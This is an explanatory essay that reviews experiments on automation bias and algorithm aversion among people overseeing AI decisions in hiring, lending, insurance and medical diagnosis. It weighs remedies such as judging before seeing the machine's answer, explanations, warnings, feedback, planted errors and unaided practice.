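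Such proof would have limits. An agency could plant 200 errors among ordinary cases and count how many its reviewers caught, but the result might not hold a year later, after the reviewers had grown used to the software or the vendor had updated it. Democratic approval also suits a welfare office better than a private bank. The test is still worth running despite these limits, but it should be repeated because reviewers' habits and the software can change.

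### An experiment with discriminatory advice

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, tested whether professionals would stop an AI system from discriminating. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes, to measure how well they would do as employees. They also received money to invest and chose how much to pay back, to measure how well they would do as borrowers.

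The researchers then trained two kinds of AI model to predict the results. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, among other things, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" models used neither. 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking each chose between 12 pairs of applicants. About a third had no AI, a third had a fair model and a third had a generic one. Those with a generic model were told that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

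The professionals followed the generic models as readily as the fair ones. Without AI, they favoured women over men. With a fair model this preference disappeared, and with a generic model they favoured men. The generic models also led them to disfavour Italian applicants, while the fair ones didn't reduce bias by nationality. The professionals' own preferences affected their choices about equally with and without AI.

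Yet even when the AI clearly preferred one applicant, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the problem as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. The professionals overruled the AI often, but no more often when it was discriminating. Their override rate would have impressed a regulator, but it gave no extra protection to applicants facing discrimination.

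This counts against the idea that awareness is enough, because the overseers had been warned about the very fault they were supposed to correct. But they had little reason to correct it, since nobody had appointed them to prevent discrimination. They earned more if the people they chose performed well, and most would have earned more by following either kind of model every time. In interviews afterwards, 13 of the participants tended to put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and wanted clearer guidance on when to override. The results show what to expect from staff with ordinary commercial incentives. A reviewer with a clear duty to prevent discrimination and no bonus at stake might do better. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), a summary from the same research centre, concludes that human oversight alone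 can't prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

### What a right to review still offers

Defenders of these laws can accept most of this evidence and still want a right to human review, because much of it is about people who check mostly correct outputs one after another. A reviewer who handles complaints has fewer cases, a reason to suspect an error in each, and an applicant who can supply information the machine lacked, such as proof that a recorded debt belongs to someone else.

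A reviewer can also make more mistakes and still improve the results if she sees only contested decisions and these are wrong more often than the rest. If a machine is right 95% of the time and she corrects 40% of its errors, she improves the results only if she wrongly overturns less than about 2% of its correct decisions. If only 60% of contested decisions are right and she corrects the same share of errors, that limit rises to about 27%.

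The right has value even when the reviewer changes nothing, because the applicant can make her case to someone who has to respond, and a named person has to take responsibility for the outcome. The right has this value only if the reviewer can reverse the decision and knows the reasons for it. In OQ's case, the bank's staff probably couldn't have explained the score.

Many people who could contest a decision never do. Most denials by private Medicare plans, for example, go unchallenged. People also can't see some of the errors that affect them. A woman can tell a bank that it has her income wrong, but she can't see from her own refusal that its system turns down women more often than equally reliable men. Someone has to examine the decisions as a group to find that out, but a right to have one's own case reviewed doesn't require anyone to do this.

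## Designs meant to keep human judgment active

Under the AI Act, a loan officer should remain aware that she may rely on a system too much, but the Act doesn't specify how a bank can keep her aware of this. Researchers have proposed several remedies and tested some of them.

A remedy has to do more than make people follow the machine less often. In the earlier example, the reviewer is 70% accurate and the machine is 90% accurate, so the machine is right in about 79% of their disagreements. If she accepts its answer in 80 of every 100 disagreements, without being able to tell when it is right, she is right in about 67. If a remedy makes her equally suspicious of every answer and she accepts only 60, she is right in about 56. Her harmful switches fall from 17 to 13, but her helpful ones fall from 63 to 47.

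### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

In one design, the reviewer records her own answer before the software shows its answer, and may then revise hers. She has to examine the case without the software's answer as a starting point, and that answer affects her decision only if it changes her mind.

Making a judgment before seeing the AI's answer is one of several "cognitive forcing functions", procedures that interrupt quick judgments and make people think analytically. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), these procedures come from fields like medicine and aviation. For example, a doctor might have to name an alternative diagnosis before accepting the obvious one.

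*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three forcing designs on 199 people and found that they reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, and people who enjoy demanding thinking benefited more than others. A researcher quoted in *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, expects doctors and lawyers to tolerate such designs better than consumers, who usually abandon systems that demand effort.

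A trial with doctors and medical students was less encouraging. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 48 participants, 18 of them final-year medical students, to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in tests, but edited its recommendations so that 90% were correct for the first ten sounds, then 60%, then 50%, and finally none. Half of the participants saw each recommendation before listening. The others listened and answered first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer.

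Average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block, the doctors who judged first scored 52%, and those who saw the recommendation first scored 65%. Since there were only two possible answers and the AI was always wrong, these figures are also the shares of wrong recommendations that the doctors rejected, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

The doctors who judged first didn't become significantly less accurate in their initial answers, so tiredness or harder sounds can't easily explain the drop. They gave up initial answers that were better than their final ones. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the doctors came to doubt themselves before they doubted the AI, since confidence in their initial answers fell faster than their trust in the system. Writing down an answer may have made this worse, because it makes every disagreement obvious,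 and a doctor who believes the machine is 96% accurate will tend to blame herself. Only six of the 48 mentioned afterwards, without prompting, that the AI had become less reliable.

The trial is better evidence that judging first didn't help than that it did harm. The groups' results changed differently over the four blocks, by more than chance would easily explain. But with 24 doctors in each group and large differences between individuals, the gap in the last block wouldn't be statistically significant by itself. In that block the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, so the AI's errors weren't the only change. Real failures are often subtler than a fall from 90% to zero within 40 cases, and doctors normally know more about the patient.

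The result doesn't directly contradict the 2021 experiment, which compared forcing designs against explanations rather than against a bare recommendation. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of this research, still counts cognitive forcing among the methods with positive effects, though it describes the results for all methods as mixed. Committing to an answer could also encourage people to reject good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes doctors who frequently dismiss accurate AI suggestions in favour of their first impressions.

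Judging first also leaves a record of what the doctor thought on her own, which is useful whether or not she changes her behaviour. If a doctor is right about 75% of heart sounds and her errors are independent of the AI's, her first answers would match a 90% accurate AI about 70% of the time, but would match an AI that was always wrong only 25% of the time. A hospital that tracked the rate of agreement could notice the malfunction even if none of its doctors did.

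### Explanations

If the software shows how it reached an answer, the reviewer might notice a bad reason, but research summarised in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) suggests that explanations prevent blind acceptance only if they make checking easier or more worthwhile than trusting the answer. Suppose a system recommends refusing a claim because the illness began before the policy did. If it highlights the date of onset in the hospital's letter, the reviewer can check the reason in seconds. A chart showing that the date counted heavily against the claimant wouldn't help the reviewer check whether the system read it correctly.

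In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues tested explanations of the second kind. They asked 200 people to judge whether each of 12 used cars was worth more than $15,000, then showed them an AI's answer. About half of the participants also saw how much each feature of the car had influenced the AI. The researchers had altered some of the data so that the AI was wrong half the time. On average, participants switched from a right answer to a wrong one about once and from a wrong answer to a right one 0.6 times.

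Matschak and colleagues conclude that explanations can have opposing effects. People who found the AI more transparent also thought it more competent and gave it more responsibility for the outcome, and both attitudes were associated with more harmful switching. Once the researchers accounted for these attitudes, perceived transparency was associated with less harmful switching.

This is weaker evidence against explanations than it seems. The study randomized who saw an explanation, but not who found the AI transparent. The correlation between seeing an explanation and switching harmfully was only 0.105, which in a sample of 200 could easily be due to chance. Participants also rated the AI after finishing the task, so some who had followed it often may have rated it as transparent to justify doing so. Perceived transparency had almost the same overall association with helpful switching (0.174)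 as with harmful switching (0.173), which suggests that people who felt they understood the AI followed it more often without getting better at choosing when to follow it.

Explanations did better in two experiments in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (de Jong et al., 2025). In one, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. The researchers also tested partial explanations, meant to make people work out the rest themselves. These reduced reliance on wrong suggestions compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. In both tasks, people can check an answer once they are shown what to look at, but they can't verify the price of a used car from a chart.

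### Warnings about AI error

A warning is very easy to add and is the obvious way to comply with a law that requires awareness. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments that tested warnings. Participants diagnosed a fictitious disease by judging which of two colours of cell was more common in a picture. The AI was right about 50 of the 60 pictures and wrong about the other ten, which all had the same 60–40 split of colours. The table shows how often participants misclassified those ten.

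| Experiment | No warning | Warning | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: "20% of the recommendations made by the AI are wrong" | 29% | 13% | Not tested |
| 2: a general message that AI can be biased and make errors | 30% | 17% | Not tested |
| 3: the same general message | 35% | 32% | 4% |

The warning worked in the first two experiments but made no significant difference in the third while the AI was on. The third also shows that a warning's benefit can be small compared with the harm from the AI, since people almost never made this mistake without it.

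Vicente and Matute then switched the AI off to see whether people would keep making its mistake. In the third experiment, unwarned participants got such pictures wrong 24% of the time, compared with 15% for those who had been warned and 6% for those who had never had the AI. They conclude that the warning protected people from learning the AI's bias. That may be true, since only the unwarned group did significantly worse than the group without AI, but the warned and unwarned groups didn't differ significantly from each other.

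In the first experiment, another group read that 80% of the recommendations were correct, which is the same information in a more positive form. This group misclassified 20% of the ten pictures. Vicente and Matute recommend emphasising the error rate, but the difference between 13% and 20% could be due to chance.

The warnings didn't seem to make people reject good advice. In the third experiment, the AI was right about the pictures with the opposite colour split. Participants misjudged 13% of these without the AI, 3% with the AI and no warning, and 5% with the AI and a warning. However, the other pictures were so easy that people hardly needed help, so the experiments couldn't reveal much loss of helpful reliance on the AI.

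Most participants in the third experiment knew that the AI made mistakes. About 85% of those who had read the warning said they had noticed errors, and they estimated the error rate at 20%, close to the true 17%. But a person can know how often a machine is wrong without knowing which of its answers to reject.

### Questions and counter-evidence

Jovchevski and colleagues propose two tools that adapt to each case. A reflection machine prompts the user with questions before she acts. For a claims reviewer, these might include why the system recommended a refusal, what else could explain the conflicting dates, or whether anything about this patient is unusual. A built-in defeater displays evidence against the system's output. In their medical example, a system diagnoses condition A from a scan, and the defeater shows laboratory results that fit condition B better.

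One objection is that the questioning software could be biased too, and that people might defer to it. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that it gives the user no answer to defer to. This is only partly convincing, because a question can steer people. If the software asks a reviewer whether the claimant might be exaggerating, the reviewer will read the file differently than if it asks whether the hospital made a mistake.

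Jovchevski and colleagues acknowledge that people might also answer the questions mechanically, and suggest follow-up questions that are hard to predict and depend on what the user has written. They also acknowledge that too many defeaters would overload people, who might start ignoring them, and that neither tool suits decisions people must make within seconds.

They offer these tools mainly as a remedy for strong automation bias. But someone with that bias has already seen contrary evidence, so more of it will help only if it also lowers her trust in the system. Defeaters seem better suited to someone who never opened the hospital's letter. Defeaters also depend on the software finding the right evidence. If the system misread the date in the letter, a defeater built on the same model may misread it too.

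Jovchevski and colleagues argue for both tools but don't test them. A useful test would compare how often each tool leads people to reject wrong outputs with how often it leads them to reject right ones, since a system that questions every answer could easily cause both.

### The machine as a second opinion

Cabitza and Natali, in *Open, Multiple, Adjunct. Decision Support at the Time of Relational AI* (2022), describe "hybrid agencies" made up of experts and their AI tools. They want the AI to be an adjunct to the experts' work, staying in the background or giving a second opinion after the expert has registered an official decision. This goes further than having experts form a judgment before they see the AI's answer, because the expert is responsible for the registered decision and any change to it is recorded.

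They also propose changes to what the machine provides. A "cautious" system gives an answer only when its confidence is high enough for the task. A "vague" one gives a short list that very probably includes the right diagnosis and leaves the doctor to choose. A "multiple" system shows advice from several models, including where that advice conflicts, and an "analogical" one shows similar past cases so the doctor can make her own comparison. Some of these designs deliberately slow people down to encourage what Cabitza and Natali call "constructive distrust".

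Their two-page proposal contains no experiment, but breast screening provides some evidence. When AI checked mammograms only after two human readers, the extra step found more cancers with few extra recalls. The readers had already finished unaided, so they couldn't rely on the AI. Some participants in *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems*, a study of AI safety in healthcare, also wanted AI to check their scan readings in the background. They worried about the reverse, where clinicians have to check every area the AI highlights.

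However, a second opinion saves no human work and may not suit every task. When Cabitza and Campagner compared ways of combining doctors with AI for MRI scans, X-rays, endoscopy and heart tracings, they found no single procedure was best for all four.

### Feedback and planted errors

Most experiments give people little chance to learn when a machine is reliable. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human-AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 studies behind Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 analysis. In the typical study, people had a single session with no practice, judged about 30 cases, and were never told which answers were right. Only ten studies gave this feedback in any condition.

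Berger and colleagues then estimated synergy under different conditions.

| | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | +0.12 | −0.17 |
| Studies with AI explanations | +0.30 | −0.31 |

A lack of feedback could help explain why explanations from AI systems so often disappoint. A reviewer who learns whether her decisions were right may discover that the system is usually wrong when it relies on the date of diagnosis, and she can use that the next time she sees this explanation. Without feedback, she can only judge whether an explanation sounds sensible.

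The evidence is tentative, as Berger and colleagues say. Both estimates with feedback are compatible with no synergy, and the +0.30 comes from only 24 measured effects. No study in the set assigned feedback at random, so the studies with feedback may have differed from those without it in other ways. Shaw and Nave's chatbot experiment did randomly assign feedback, together with payment for right answers, and the combination made people more selective, as a good remedy should.

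Feedback at work often arrives late or never, but planting cases with known answers makes prompt feedback possible. In airport security, software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags, then tells the screener whether she caught them. In *A human in the loop is not a control*, Neely (2026), a consultant, proposes a similar approach to AI oversight, in which companies would add known errors to the cases people review, measure how many they catch, and set thresholds at which the machine must hand over the decision.

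Suppose a claims reviewer checks 120 files a day, and the insurer replaces three of them with test claims that carry a deliberately wrong recommendation. Checking these takes 12 minutes of her day. If the real system is wrong 1% of the time, she now sees about four errors a day instead of one, so she has more reason to stay alert. After 20 working days she has seen 60 planted errors. If she caught 24 of them, her true catch rate is probably between 28% and 52%. That range is too wide for judging one person, but pooling results from a team of ten would narrow it to about 36% to 44%.

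The planted errors have to resemble the machine's real ones, or reviewers will learn to spot only the planted ones. The insurer must also make sure that no planted refusal reaches a customer. It should count how often reviewers overrule correct answers, because reviewers punished only for missed errors can protect themselves by objecting to everything. In Linda Skitka's 2000 study, which Jovchevski and colleagues discuss, people made fewer errors of both omission and commission when they were held accountable for their overall accuracy, but not when they were held accountable for a different part of the task.

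Planted errors can also show whether people and software still work well together after either has changed. The legal scholar Nicholson Price told Michigan Law that hospitals need to monitor the combination of human and AI over time. Anthropic planted dangerous commands in its coding study to measure the testers' attention, not to improve it.

### Rotation and practice without the machine

The remaining remedy is to have people do the whole task without AI at regular intervals. An insurer could have each reviewer spend one day a week settling claims from scratch and the other days checking the machine's decisions. This should help preserve the skill reviewers need to recognise a bad recommendation. It would also break up long stretches of monitoring.

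The evidence for this is indirect and not entirely favourable. If AI did cause the Polish doctors' detection rates to fall, then merely alternating between working with and without AI isn't enough, because they were still doing some colonoscopies without it. But nobody had designed their unaided days as training.

Practising without the AI on real cases can harm patients if the AI would have caught something the doctor missed. Using past cases with known outcomes avoids this and gives immediate feedback, though it takes time away from patients. The doctor can also decide alone and have the AI check her afterwards, so that she gets practice and the patient still benefits from the software. Schlicker and colleagues similarly think that judging first may help preserve diagnostic skill, even though it didn't improve accuracy in their trial.

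### Choosing between the remedies

| Remedy | Main cost | Evidence that it reduces harmful reliance | Effect on helpful reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging first | A full human judgment in every case | Mixed | Could fall if people cling to their first answers |
| Explanations | Time to read them | Mixed, and better where people can check the answer | May rise along with harmful reliance |
| Warnings | Almost none | Worked in two of three experiments | Little change in an easy task |
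| Questions and counter-evidence | Time, and building the tools | Mostly theoretical | Unknown |
| Second opinion | All the original human work, plus the extra checks | Promising in breast screening | Keeps much of it, since the AI can still raise missed cases |
| Feedback and planted errors | A small share of working time | Promising for feedback, mostly untested for planted errors | Held up in one experiment with feedback and payment |
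| Unaided practice | Slower or worse work on some cases | Indirect | Unknown |

Feedback seems most likely to make people more selective, because it shows them when the machine is wrong. Warnings and extra effort can make people more cautious without showing them where caution is needed. Planted errors are also the only remedy here that lets an organisation check whether the others are working, which is a good reason to adopt them first.

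Several of the remedies use up the time that the AI was supposed to save. If an insurer's AI agent handles 1,200 claims a day, having people judge every claim first, at four minutes each, would take ten full-time reviewers. An insurer with two reviewers could reserve that procedure for claims where a mistake would be serious and hard to reverse, such as claims for cancer treatment. For the rest, it could let the agent decide the simplest claims and have people review finished batches, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest for AI agents. The insurer could plant errors in the batches to measure what the reviewers miss.
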